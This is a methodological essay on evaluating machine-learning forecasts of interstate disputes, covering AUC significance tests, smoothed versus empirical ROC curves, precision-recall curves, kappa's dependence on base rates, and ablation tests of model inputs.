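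The random split put many of the same rivalries in both the training and test sets. More than half of all disputes went into the training set, so if a dyad in the test set had three other disputes, the chance that at least one of them was in the training set was about 92%. One of the seven inputs was the distance between the two capitals, which can identify a dyad just as it did in the invented example.

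The support vector machine may have benefited more from this than the network did. The version in the study does not need a straight boundary between disputes and peaceful cases. It can draw a curved one by comparing each new case with training cases. Its score for a case x is

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where yᵢ is +1 if training case i was a dispute and −1 if it was peaceful, ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two cases' inputs, and b is a constant. The weight αᵢ is zero for training cases well inside their own side of the boundary. The larger γ is, the faster a training case loses its influence as the inputs become less alike.

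Habtemariam and colleagues chose a γ of 16.75, and Habtemariam's 2005 thesis on the same comparison reports that the inputs ran from −2 to 2 after rescaling. If a training case differs from the new case only by 2.5 points on the 20-point democracy scale, the rescaled difference is 0.5, and the training case has exp(−16.75 × 0.5²), or about 1.5%, of the influence of an identical one. A training case that differs on a yes-or-no input such as contiguity has practically no influence. The closest matches will often be other years of the same dyad, so part of the machine's higher AUC may come from matching test cases to training cases from the same dyad. Putting all years of each dyad in either the training set or the test set would show how much.

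The thesis also describes trying several scales for the inputs and keeping the range from −2 to 2 because it gave the best results for the support vector machine. It describes choosing γ by cross-validation within the training set, but does not make clear whether the scale was chosen on the test set. If it was, some of the gap in AUC comes from trying several scales on the same test data and keeping the best.

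Habtemariam and colleagues tested the gap with a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1983 for two AUCs from the same cases:

z = (A₁ − A₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

A₁ and A₂ are the AUCs, SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors, and r is the correlation between the errors. Because both models are tested on the same cases, an unusually easy set of disputes will raise both AUCs. The gap between them therefore varies less than it would if each model had its own test set, and the last term accounts for this.

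The standard errors were 0.00998 for the network and 0.01022 for the support vector machine. If the two AUCs are uncorrelated (r = 0), the standard error of the gap is √(0.0000996 + 0.0001044), or 0.0143, and z is 0.03/0.0143, or about 2.1. The study reports a z of 2.697, which requires a standard error of 0.0111 and therefore a correlation of about 0.39. That correlation is approximate because the AUCs are rounded. It would be about 0.22 if the true gap were 0.034, and about 0.54 if it were 0.026.

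Both values of z exceed 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level. With the reported value, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.008 to 0.052, so the advantage could be trivial or fairly large. The standard errors may be slightly too small. An approximation from Hanley and McNeil's 1982 article gives about 0.013 for each model, which would reduce z from 2.7 to 2.1 even with the correlation of 0.39.

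The study did not include a logit, so a significant gap between these two models does not show whether either is better than one. The omission is surprising because the thesis was meant to test whether artificial intelligence techniques could do better than standard logistic regression. The closest thing to a baseline is a support vector machine that used only contiguity and had an AUC of 0.728. A logit with all seven inputs would probably do better, and might reach 0.81 or 0.84.

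### DeLong's test and the bootstrap

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published a more direct test in 1988. It estimates the uncertainty of the gap from the individual cases, so the researcher needs no separate figure for r. For each dispute, the researcher calculates the share of peaceful cases that each model ranks below it, and subtracts one model's share from the other's. For each peaceful case, the researcher does the same with the share of disputes that rank above it. Both sets of differences have the same average, which is the gap in AUC. The variance of the gap is then approximately

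V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀,

where V₁ is the variance of the differences among the n₁ disputes and V₀ is the variance among the n₀ peaceful cases. Dividing the gap by the square root of this sum gives z.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 392 disputes, because dividing by n₀, the 26,345 peaceful cases, makes the formula's second term tiny. A standard error of 0.0111 implies that the difference between the two models' placements of a dispute has a standard deviation of about 0.22. So one model often places a dispute 20 percentage points higher among the peaceful cases than the other does, but on average the support vector machine places disputes only 3 points higher.

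The bootstrap reaches a similar answer by simulation. The researcher draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the test set, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then calculates both AUCs on this sample, records the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps forms an interval. If it excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were in the test set.

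The usual forms of both methods treat dyad-years as independent. But if the support vector machine ranks one dispute between India and Pakistan much higher than the network does, it will probably do the same for their next dispute, because the inputs have hardly changed. Several disputes from one rivalry therefore provide less evidence than the same number from different rivalries, and the same applies to a dyad's peaceful years, which are even more alike.

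To allow for this, the researcher can resample whole dyads, keeping all the years of each dyad together. If a dyad's differences tend to point the same way, the gap will vary more from sample to sample, because drawing a rivalry twice or leaving it out changes several disputes at once. For equal groups of m disputes, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the differences within a dyad. Suppose that the 392 test disputes came from 98 dyads with four disputes each, and that ρ was 0.3. The variance would be 1.9 times as large, and z would fall from 2.697 to just under 1.96. Those values are invented, but they are not extreme, so the published result may not be significant once the test allows for repeated disputes. Resampling dyads could narrow the interval only if the differences within dyads tended to cancel out, which is unlikely when the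 inputs change so slowly.

Even this correction is incomplete, because different dyads can share a country or a crisis. These methods also treat the fitted models as fixed. A different random draw of 1,000 training cases would change both the network and the support vector machine, and different starting weights would also change the network. Repeating the experiment with many training sets would show how much the gap depends on the draw.

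### Smoothed and empirical curves

When a test set has very few events, the ranking of models can depend on how the researcher draws the ROC curve. In 2020 Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis compared several models of civil war onset on a test set with only 11 onsets. They reported that a model with inputs from theories of conflict escalation had the highest AUC. They calculated the AUCs from smoothed curves, although they mentioned smoothing only as a way to make the curves easier to read.

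The ROC curves in the previous section were empirical, which means that they rise by one step for each event in the test set. To smooth a curve, Blair and Sambanis assumed that the scores of onsets and of peaceful cases follow two bell curves after a suitable transformation. The AUC is then

Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)],

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for onsets, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for peaceful cases, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

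Smoothing an ROC curve can change which model has the higher AUC. If a model ranks eight of 11 onsets above 97% of the peaceful cases and the other three above only 5%, its empirical AUC is (8 × 0.97 + 3 × 0.05)/11, or 0.72. When the scores are rescaled so that the peaceful cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the onsets have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 1.57, and the formula gives a smoothed AUC of 0.69. A second model with an AUC of 0.70 on both curves would rank below the first model on empirical AUC but above it on smoothed AUC.

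In 2021 Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward argued that this had happened. They said that the escalation model's lead depended entirely on smoothing, and that models using structural features of countries did better with the standard empirical curves and some other corrections. Blair and Sambanis replied that their critics' whole case rested on the choice of curve, which they considered a minor technical question. They maintained that their theory-based models did at least as well as the alternatives across a range of measures.

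With 11 onsets, an empirical curve has 11 large steps. A smooth curve may be closer to what a much larger test set would show, but only if the bell curves are about right, and 11 onsets are too few to check that. The smoothed area also no longer equals the share of pairs of an onset and a non-onset in the actual data that the model ranked correctly, which is what most readers understand by AUC. Researchers who smooth their curves should therefore report both areas.

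When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the comparison, the escalation model's lead disappeared on the empirical curves. Smoothing changed the AUC by 0.05, as much as the difference between the best and worst models. They also noted that neither side had discussed whether the differences in AUC were statistically significant, and they tested these differences on the smoothed curves, which favoured the escalation model. The escalation model had an AUC of 0.85 (bootstrap interval 0.66 to 0.95), and the next best model had an AUC of 0.82 (0.64 to 0.95). The z values for the escalation model against the four alternatives were only 0.42, 0.64, 0.67 and 1.09.

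The lead over the next best model was 0.03, the same as the gap between the support vector machine and the network, but its z was 0.42 instead of 2.697 because there were 11 events instead of 392. With only 11 events, moving one onset from the middle of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by about 0.045, which is more than the disputed lead.

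## Counting false alarms when disputes are rare

A model can rank most disputes above most peaceful cases and still be wrong in nearly all its warnings, because peaceful cases far outnumber disputes. In Lagazio and Russett's study of 1885 to 1992, the neural network correctly classified 82.4% of the Cold War disputes in its test set and 72.2% of the peaceful dyad-years, but it gave 28 false alarms for every dispute it caught.

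### Balanced training

Lagazio and Russett fitted their network to equal numbers of disputes and peaceful cases, a method known as balanced training. They gave two reasons. The first is that peaceful dyad-years are repetitive, so they contain little information about what leads to a dispute. The second is that fitting adjusts the network in response to its errors, so if 97% of the cases are peaceful, nearly all of the adjustments make it better at recognizing peace.

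The network had eight inputs, all measured the year before. Five described power and opportunity: whether the two countries were allied, whether they were neighbours, how far apart their capitals were, whether either was a major power, and how unequal their capabilities were. The other three were the less democratic country's democracy score, trade between the two as a share of the less dependent country's economy, and the number of international organizations both belonged to.

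The Cold War data match those that Habtemariam and colleagues used, with 892 dispute onsets in 27,737 dyad-years. The training set contained 564 of those disputes and 564 peaceful cases, chosen at random. A separate validation set of 322 cases had only 10 disputes, close to the 3.2% rate in the full data. Lagazio and Russett stopped training when the network's average squared error on the validation set reached a minimum. They hoped that the balanced training set would help the network detect disputes while the validation set kept it from forecasting too many. The remaining 318 disputes and 25,969 peaceful cases formed the test set.

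Ten disputes are very few to base such a correction on, and the correction had little effect. A second network used the same training set, but a balanced validation set determined when its training stopped. Its hit rate was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for the preferred network, and its false-alarm rate was 29.8%, compared with 27.8%.

A third network, trained on 382 disputes and 10,712 peaceful cases, forecast no disputes, although its test set contained 418. Lagazio and Russett concluded that a large sample corrects a logit's bias towards the common outcome but not a network's. But the 2000 logit also forecast no disputes, and the threshold may explain both results. Lagazio and Russett's networks have one output for dispute and one for peace, and forecasting the outcome with the higher output works much like using a threshold of 0.50.

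Balancing the training set has nearly the same effect as lowering that threshold. In a model that fits well, it multiplies the predicted odds of a dispute by about 30, the ratio of peaceful cases to disputes in the full data. An output of 0.50 then corresponds to a real probability of about 3.2%. The balanced network therefore flags any pair with an above-average risk, while the unbalanced one flags a pair only if a dispute is more likely than not. The unbalanced network may have ranked the pairs just as well, and giving it a threshold of 3.2% would have made the comparison fairer.

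Lagazio and Russett also tried duplicating the disputes in the training set and adding an equal number of peaceful cases. With the natural-rate validation set, this network caught only 23.6% of disputes and had a false-alarm rate of 72.2%. They attributed the failure to overfitting, but an overfitted network should at worst approach random guessing, with equal hit and false-alarm rates. Reversing all of this network's forecasts would have given a hit rate of 76.4% and a false-alarm rate of 27.8%, almost as good as the preferred network. A mix-up of the two output labels would explain this better than overfitting, so the result is poor evidence against duplicating cases.

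### What the error table shows

The preferred network's results for the Cold War test set were as follows.

| | Dispute began | Peace held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dispute forecast** | 262 | 7,229 | 7,491 |
| **Peace forecast** | 56 | 18,740 | 18,796 |
| **Total** | 318 | 25,969 | 26,287 |

Only 262 of the network's 7,491 warnings were correct, a precision of 3.5%. The network was right in 72.3% of cases, whereas always forecasting peace would have been right in 98.8%.

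The 3.5% precision makes the network look worse than it would be in practice. Balanced training used up most of the disputes, so they made up only 1.2% of the test set, compared with 3.2% of the full data. Each test dispute therefore stands for about 2.8 disputes in the full data (892/318), while each peaceful case stands for only slightly more than one. After reweighting, a pair with a warning has about a 9% chance of a dispute, or ten false alarms per hit, and a pair without one has about a 0.8% chance. The network separates risky pairs from safe ones fairly well, but most of the pairs it flags will stay at peace that year.

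Lagazio and Russett describe their model as an improvement on earlier networks, and note that the network in the 2000 study caught only 16.7% of disputes. But that network gave only 28 warnings in its four test years, and half of them were correct. At Lagazio and Russett's hit and false-alarm rates, a model would have produced about 69 hits and 668 false alarms in the same years. The two results could be points on the same ROC curve. The comparison is also uneven because Lagazio and Russett split the Cold War data at random, so their test set included rivalries that the model had seen in other years during training.

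Counting false alarms can overstate a model's errors. If two hostile countries have a 30% chance of a dispute each year, a model that flags them every year will raise a false alarm in about 70% of years, even if its estimate of the risk is exactly right. A warning also counts as a false alarm if the dispute starts the following January.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose disputes make up a share π of all cases, and a model has a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f. Hits are then a share πh of all cases and false alarms a share (1 − π)f. Precision is the first divided by the sum of the two:

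precision = πh / [πh + (1 − π)f].

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to explain why precision collapses for rare events unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low. Dividing hits by false alarms gives a simpler version:

hits per false alarm = [π / (1 − π)] × (h / f).

The first factor is the odds of a dispute before the forecast. The second is how much a warning multiplies those odds. This second factor is 82.4/27.8, or about 3, for Lagazio and Russett's network. It is about 29 for the 2000 network, though that network gave very few warnings.

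The table shows the precision of both networks, and of an invented model, at three base rates.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 4% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced network, Cold War | 82.4% | 27.8% | 11% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Network in the 2000 study | 16.7% | 0.58% | 54% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Invented model | 80% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 1.6% |

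At a base rate of 1%, even a 5% false-alarm rate produces about six false alarms for every hit. For half of its warnings to be correct, the hypothetical model would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

The last column assumes that hit and false-alarm rates stay the same as disputes become rarer. If the base rate falls only because a researcher has added pairs of weak, far-apart states that the model never flags, precision does not change.

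Civil war forecasts have the same problem. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that uses news topics and existing armed conflict to forecast civil wars a year ahead. It detects almost 90% of outbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Because outbreaks occur in only about 2% of cases, the formula implies that about 8% of its warnings would be right. The article argues that governments and international agencies tolerate very few false alarms because their attention is scarce.

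### Why kappa rose when the forecasts got worse

Lagazio and Russett also applied their Cold War network to 11,686 dyad-years from 1885 to 1945, leaving out all but the first year of each world war. It caught 64.8% of the disputes and correctly classified 65.5% of the peaceful cases. Both figures were lower than for the Cold War. Yet Lagazio and Russett concluded that the model fitted the earlier period better, because a statistic called kappa was 0.056 for that period and 0.045 for the Cold War.

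Kappa compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy expected from giving the same number of warnings at random:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

If a model flags a share w of all cases, its chance accuracy is πw + (1 − π)(1 − w). For the Cold War, chance accuracy is 71.0% and actual accuracy is 72.3%, so kappa is 1.3/29.0, or 0.045. Kappa is 1 for perfect forecasts and about 0 for random ones.

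Lagazio and Russett used kappa so that they could directly compare results from two test sets of different sizes. But kappa depends on the base rate, which was about three times as high in the earlier test set.

| | Cold War | 1885–1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes as a share of test cases | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Hit rate | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| Peaceful cases classified correctly | 72.2% | 65.5% |
| Published kappa | 0.045 | 0.056 |
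| Kappa if disputes were 1.2% of cases | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Kappa if disputes were 3.6% of cases | 0.120 | 0.057 |

The last two rows keep each period's hit and false-alarm rates and change only the share of disputes. (Recalculating the published 0.056 from the error table gives 0.057.) At either share, the network's kappa is more than twice as high for the Cold War. The published rise therefore comes entirely from the higher share of disputes in the earlier test set. The shares differ mainly because balanced training had removed so many Cold War disputes.

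A second statistic has the same flaw. Lagazio and Russett calculated a "conditional kappa" for disputes, which is precision minus the base rate, divided by one minus the base rate. It was 0.023 for the Cold War and 0.030 for the earlier period, and they concluded that the network forecast disputes substantially better in the earlier period. Precision was higher in that period, at 6.5% compared with 3.5%, but a warning multiplied the odds of a dispute by only 1.9, compared with 3 in the Cold War.

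Kappa therefore does not support their claim that the forces behind disputes were even stronger before 1946. The weaker claim that some of the same patterns existed in both periods still stands, since a network trained only on later data did clearly better than chance on the earlier years. The drop in accuracy could mean that the causes of disputes changed, or that the network did better in the Cold War test because it had seen the same rivalries in training.

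The difference in base rates also makes the natural-rate validation set look more useful than it was. Kappa was 0.045 for the network that used it and 0.022 for the network that didn't, a difference that Lagazio and Russett found highly significant. But the second network's test set had only 167 disputes, about half as many as the first network's. If disputes had made up the same share of both test sets as they did of the first, the second network's kappa would have been about 0.040.

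### Drawing a precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision (vertical axis) against the hit rate, or recall (horizontal axis), at every threshold. Like a ROC curve, it starts at the top of the model's ranking and adds warnings one at a time. At the far right the model flags every case, so precision equals the base rate.

The two models of ten dyads from the section on ROC curves have the same AUC, 0.5625, but differ in precision. Model A ranked the two disputes 1st and 9th, and model B ranked them 4th and 6th. Model A's precision is therefore 100% at the first dispute and 2/9, or 22%, at the second, while model B's is 25% and 33%. Averaging each model's two values gives its average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 0.61 for model A and 0.29 for model B, because model A ranked a dispute first.

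For a random ranking, the area under the precision-recall curve is about equal to the share of cases that are disputes. An area of 0.20 would therefore be far better than chance if disputes made up 1% of cases, but no better than chance if they made up 20%.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that straight lines are correct between points on a ROC curve but not on a precision-recall curve. For the 2000 network, a straight line can greatly overstate precision. The network's known point has 14 hits and 14 false alarms, and at the end of the curve all 84 disputes and all 2,398 peaceful cases are flagged as disputes. If the cases in between were in random order, reaching 49 hits would take about 1,206 false alarms, for a precision of 3.9%. A straight line on the precision-recall plot would give 27%, and the area under that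 part of the curve would be 0.22 instead of 0.04.

A published precision-recall area can therefore depend on the software used to calculate it. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examined ten tools that calculate this area and warned that they can rank the same models differently. It recommends naming the tool, its version and its method, and avoiding straight-line interpolation.

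### Do ROC curves hide false alarms?

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC curves can mislead readers when events are rare. They simulated a model on two data sets, one with 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events and the other with 1,000 events and 10,000 non-events. At one point on its ROC curve, the model had 500 hits in both data sets, with 160 false alarms in the first and 1,600 in the second. The point was in the same place on both curves, but precision fell from about 76% to 24%. Beger (2016) makes the same case for international relations in *Precision-Recall Curves*, arguing that AUC overstates how well models forecast wars because it does not capture the many false alarms for every hit.

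This view has become common. *Beyond Closed Doors* (Zakotianskyi, 2025), a thesis on forecasting conflict within countries, uses the area under the precision-recall curve as its main measure and calls this established practice in the field. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that AUC can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). They simulated three models on 10,000 cases, with events making up 1%, 10% or 50% of the cases. Each model's AUC stayed the same, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. They argue that the AUC is not inflated, because it measures how well a model separates events from non-events, and that had not changed. Van Calster, Collins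 and colleagues agree in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", but add that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

Anyone who has a ROC curve and the base rate can calculate precision at every point with the formula above. But a reader who sees a false-alarm rate of 28% may not realize that it means thousands of false alarms, so Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a ROC curve can mislead people. This is a reason to publish the counts next to the curve, as Lagazio and Russett did, and to calculate precision from them, but it does not make the AUC a worse way to compare two models on the same data.

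Easy cases are a more serious problem for the AUC. In *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019) were concerned that models predicting where rare species live get unrealistically good scores when the study area is very large. Including places where the species obviously could not live is much like including every pair of weak, distant countries in a data set of disputes. Richardson and colleagues reproduced this effect by adding non-events that scored below every event. The AUC rose, while the precision-recall area stayed the same. They argue that the rise was correct because the task had become easier. But for a reader interested only in pairs that might realistically fight, the precision-recall area is the better guide.

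### Which mistakes each area counts most

The two areas can also rank models differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five gene-finding tools on a data set in which 0.8% of the candidates were real. The tool with the highest AUC, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of 0.054, while another with an AUC of 0.772 had a precision-recall area of 0.106. *When to consult precision-recall curves* (Cook and Ramadas, 2020) reports a similar reversal between two well-known predictors of corporate fraud. The one with the worse ROC curve gave fewer false alarms among the companies it ranked as most suspicious.

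*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) studied a task similar to dispute forecasting, predicting which pairs in a network will become connected. When there were ten unconnected pairs for every connected one, the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve often ranked the methods quite differently. The study recommends using the precision-recall area, calculated on unbalanced test data.

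McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show where the disagreement comes from. For each dispute, let f be the share of peaceful cases ranked above it, and w the share of all cases ranked at least as high as the dispute itself. Then

AUC = 1 − average of f

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (f / w).

Near the top of the list w is small, so dividing by it makes each false alarm count for more. Suppose a model ranks ten dyads and places the only two disputes 2nd and 9th. Moving either dispute up one place raises the AUC by 0.0625. Average precision rises by 0.25 if the first moves up, but by only 0.014 if the second does. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on which mistakes matter most to the user. McDermott and colleagues conclude that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area.

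They also looked at where the contrary advice came from. An automated search of more than 1.5 million papers, together with a manual one, found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area was better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

Because the precision-recall area emphasizes the top of the list, it can favor one group over another. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate for a group with a much lower event rate than another, the single correction that most improves the precision-recall area will almost certainly be within the higher-rate group. In the more realistic of their simulations, which used groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by the precision-recall area improved the ranking for the 5% group and worsened it for the 1% group. Results on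 four real data sets were mixed when the groups' event rates were similar, and the bias was mild even when the rates differed more.

In dispute data, the high-rate group would be pairs of old rivals, and the low-rate group would be pairs of countries that have been at peace for decades. A researcher who chooses a network's size by its precision-recall area may therefore choose a model that is better at ranking old rivals but no better at predicting disputes between long-peaceful countries. Reporting results separately for the long-peaceful pairs would show whether this had happened.

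### Choosing a measure for dispute forecasts

McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for cases where misses are much worse than false alarms. They prefer the precision-recall area when false alarms are a serious problem, only the highest-ranked cases will get attention, and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their advice supports using the AUC to compare a network with a logit, and the precision-recall area for an office that has time to review only 30 pairs of countries a year.

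Another option for that office is the partial AUC, which covers only low false-alarm rates. Richardson and colleagues favour it because it focuses on the top of the list without depending on the base rate. In their example from antibody research, a complex model led a simple one by 0.02 on the full AUC, but by 0.07 on the part with a false-alarm rate below 10%. Van Calster and colleagues object that the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the base rate and the hit rate, so a fixed limit has no basis in the consequences of a decision. For disputes, a 10% limit is too high, since it would have allowed nearly three false alarms for every dispute in the 2000 test years.

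Van Calster and colleagues also criticize the area under the precision-recall curve, because it mixes how well a model separates the two groups with how useful the model is, and because it ignores correct forecasts of peace. The last objection is weaker for disputes than for medicine. Sparing a healthy patient an operation is clearly valuable, but few governments gain much from learning that two distant countries will stay at peace.

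*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer, notes that neither area shows how much work the false alarms will create. A table of hits and false alarms for the top 30, 100 and 300 pairs would show this directly.

Precision cannot be compared directly across these studies because disputes made up different shares of their test cases: 3.4% in the 2000 study, 1.2% in Lagazio and Russett's, and 1.5% in the comparison by Habtemariam and colleagues. Richardson and colleagues found that subtracting this base rate from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, does not make the results comparable, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each model's curve. With the full ROC curves, a researcher can use the precision formula to redraw every precision-recall curve at the same base rate. This corrects for balanced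 training sets, which use up disputes and leave fewer for testing, but not for differences in the pairs and years that each study covers.

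## Removing variables to see what a model relies on

Counts of hits and false alarms describe a model's forecasts as a whole but don't show which inputs the forecasts depend on. Nobody can read this from a network's weights either, so several teams have removed or altered one input at a time and measured how the forecasts changed. Although the teams used nearly the same Cold War data, they ranked trade, democracy or contiguity first, depending on the test.

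### Refitting without an input

The most direct test is ablation, in which the researcher fits a model with all the inputs, refits it without one of them, and scores both versions on the same test cases. The fall in AUC measures how much worse the forecasts become without that input. After refitting, the remaining inputs may make up for the missing one. The researcher should also repeat any tuning, such as the choice of penalty, because settings that suit seven inputs may not suit six.

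The fall in AUC needs a confidence interval, which can come from DeLong's test for two AUCs measured on the same cases or from a bootstrap that resamples whole dyads. Because the full and reduced models share most of their inputs, their errors are usually highly correlated, and the interval is narrower than it would be for two unrelated models.

A network's results also vary from one run to the next, because training starts from random weights and can settle on different solutions. If the AUC varies by 0.005 between runs, a single run of each version cannot show that removing an input lowers the AUC by 0.003. The researcher should train the network with and without the input, using perhaps 20 random starts for each version, then report the average fall in AUC and how much it varied.

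The final step is to remove related inputs together. Overlapping inputs can replace one another, so removing them one at a time can make all of them look useless.

### Overlapping inputs

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs: whether two countries are neighbours and whether their capitals are close together. The invented data cover 10,000 dyad-years.

| | Dyad-years | Disputes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
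| Neighbours with close capitals | 1,900 | 190 | 10% |
| Only one of the two | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Neither | 7,900 | 79 | 1% |

The two inputs agree in 98% of cases. The next table shows the results of different tests of the distance between capitals. The expected number of disputes is the sum of the model's probabilities.

| Test | AUC | Expected disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 0.765 | 281 |
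| Remove distance and refit | 0.756 | 281 |
| Remove both inputs and refit | 0.500 | 281 |
| Shuffle distance without refitting | 0.715 | 296 |
| Use distance alone | 0.756 | 281 |
| Set all capitals to "close" without refitting | 0.756 | 680 |

Removing both distance and contiguity lowers the AUC by 0.265, because the model then gives every dyad the same probability. Removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.009, so testing the variables one at a time would wrongly suggest that geography hardly matters.

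Shuffling, also known as a permutation test, gives each dyad the distance value of another dyad chosen at random. The fall is 0.050, more than five times the fall from removing distance and refitting, because the fitted model still weights distance as before, though the values are now noise. Shuffling measures how much a fitted model uses an input, while refitting measures how much worse the forecasts would be without it. Shuffling is much quicker for a large network, but it creates odd combinations, such as neighbours whose capitals are an ocean apart.

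Using distance alone shows how well it predicts disputes without the other inputs. An input can predict well alone and still add almost nothing to the others, as distance does here. It can also predict poorly alone but matter a great deal in combination, as alliances would if they reduced the risk between neighbours and raised it between distant countries.

Setting every dyad to "close" more than doubles the expected number of disputes. It gives the same AUC as removing distance and refitting the model, because a value shared by every dyad cannot help to rank them. Distance would therefore look far more important in a test that counts forecast disputes than in a test of ranking.

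### Removal tests on the dispute data

Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey (2007) come closest to an ablation of a dispute network in *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes*. They trained a network with ten hidden units on Cold War data, using training and test sets the same sizes as Habtemariam and colleagues'. The AUC was 0.82 with all seven inputs. Removing one input at a time lowered it to 0.791 without trade, 0.795 without the capability ratio, 0.795 without democracy, 0.803 without alliances, 0.808 without distance, 0.814 without contiguity and 0.817 without the variable for major powers.

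Marwala and colleagues imply, but do not state, that they refitted the network after removing each variable, and they report no confidence intervals or results from repeated starts. By a rough calculation, each AUC on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 0.01. If the errors of the full and reduced networks had a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error for each fall in AUC would be about ±0.012. The falls for trade, capability, democracy and alliances would then be clearly above zero, the fall for distance would be borderline, and those for contiguity and major power could be zero. The AUCs after removing trade, capability or democracy differ by less than 0.004, too little to rank the three.

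Contiguity's low position is surprising, since it had a strong effect in the 2000 network. It probably ranks low because it overlaps with distance and major-power status. Neighbouring countries usually have closer capitals, and the filter for politically relevant dyads keeps non-contiguous pairs only if they include a major power. A network without contiguity can therefore still get much of the same information from the other two variables.

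Marwala and colleagues also compared the four inputs they ranked highest with the three they ranked lowest, which were contiguity, distance and major power. Over part of the ROC curve, the three "least significant" inputs did better than the top four. They concluded that the network needed these inputs despite their low ranks. The result fits the overlap explanation, but removing all three inputs from the full model would have tested it more directly.

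The random split may also have inflated the apparent importance of trade and the capability ratio. Their values differ slightly for almost every dyad, which helps a flexible model identify rivals that were in the training set. A yes-or-no input is much less useful for this. Repeating the test with whole dyads held out would show how large the effect is.

### A small fall in AUC among the most dangerous dyads

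Even an accurately measured fall in AUC can mislead about how much an input matters, because AUC covers the whole ranking. Suppose a model ranks 84 disputes and 2,398 peaceful cases, the numbers in the test years of the 2000 study, and 14 of its top 28 cases are disputes. Without the count of peaceful years, those 14 disputes drop until about 120 peaceful cases rank above each of them, while all other cases stay in the same order. If only peaceful cases replace them, the top 28 contains no disputes, yet AUC falls by less than 0.01.

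The top 28 now contain no disputes at all. But on average about seven peaceful cases already ranked above each of the 14, so the fall in AUC is only

(14/84) × (120 − 7)/2,398 ≈ 0.008.

An office that can examine only 28 dyads a year has lost every useful warning, even though the change in AUC is well within the error for a test set of this size. An ablation should therefore also report how many disputes remain among the 30 or 100 highest-ranked cases. Marwala and colleagues report only the AUC and the curves. Removing contiguity lowered their AUC by 0.006, but the loss at the top of the list could be larger.

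### Extreme settings

Without changing their network, Habtemariam and colleagues set one input to its highest or lowest value for every test case, kept the other inputs at their real values, and counted the forecasts again. With the original data, the network gave 7,178 warnings, of which 297 were hits.

With democracy set to its maximum, the network forecast no disputes. The study reports that setting the capability ratio to its maximum cut conflict by 98%, and setting contiguity to its minimum cut it by 45%. These percentages refer to the network's 297 hits, not all its warnings. Minimum contiguity left 164 hits but reduced total warnings by 61%. The maximum capability ratio left 3 hits, a loss of 99% rather than the reported 98%. Maximum distance removed 31% of the hits, universal alliances 20%, maximum trade about 7%, and the absence of major powers 3%.

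The counts depend on the threshold of 0.50. If changing an input lowers every probability, all the warnings can disappear even though the same dyads still rank highest. With the capability ratio at its minimum, the network forecast disputes more often, so hits rose from 297 to 373 and false alarms rose from 6,881 to 19,416.

The altered cases also describe dyads that do not exist, which is a more basic problem. The democracy input is the score of the less democratic country, so raising it to its maximum treats the United States and the Soviet Union as two full democracies during the Cold War. Raising the capability ratio to its maximum gives two evenly matched rivals the imbalance of the most unequal dyad in the data. Setting contiguity to zero for two neighbouring minor powers produces a dyad that the filter would have excluded. The training data contain nothing like these cases, so the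 forecasts depend on how the fitted curves happen to continue beyond the data.

The support vector machine's results were harder to interpret. Its hits fell from 295 to 205 with democracy at its minimum and to 35 with democracy at its maximum, so both extremes appeared to make it forecast peace more often. When the researchers set all seven inputs to extreme values at once, it always forecast peace.

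The formula for the machine's score probably explains this. For a dyad unlike any in the training set, the score is close to the formula's constant, which seems to have been on the peaceful side. At maximum trade, the machine gave no warnings. Habtemariam and colleagues considered the network easier to interpret because its answers moved in consistent directions. But an S-shaped curve continues smoothly into regions without data, so the network's consistency there is not evidence that its answers are right.

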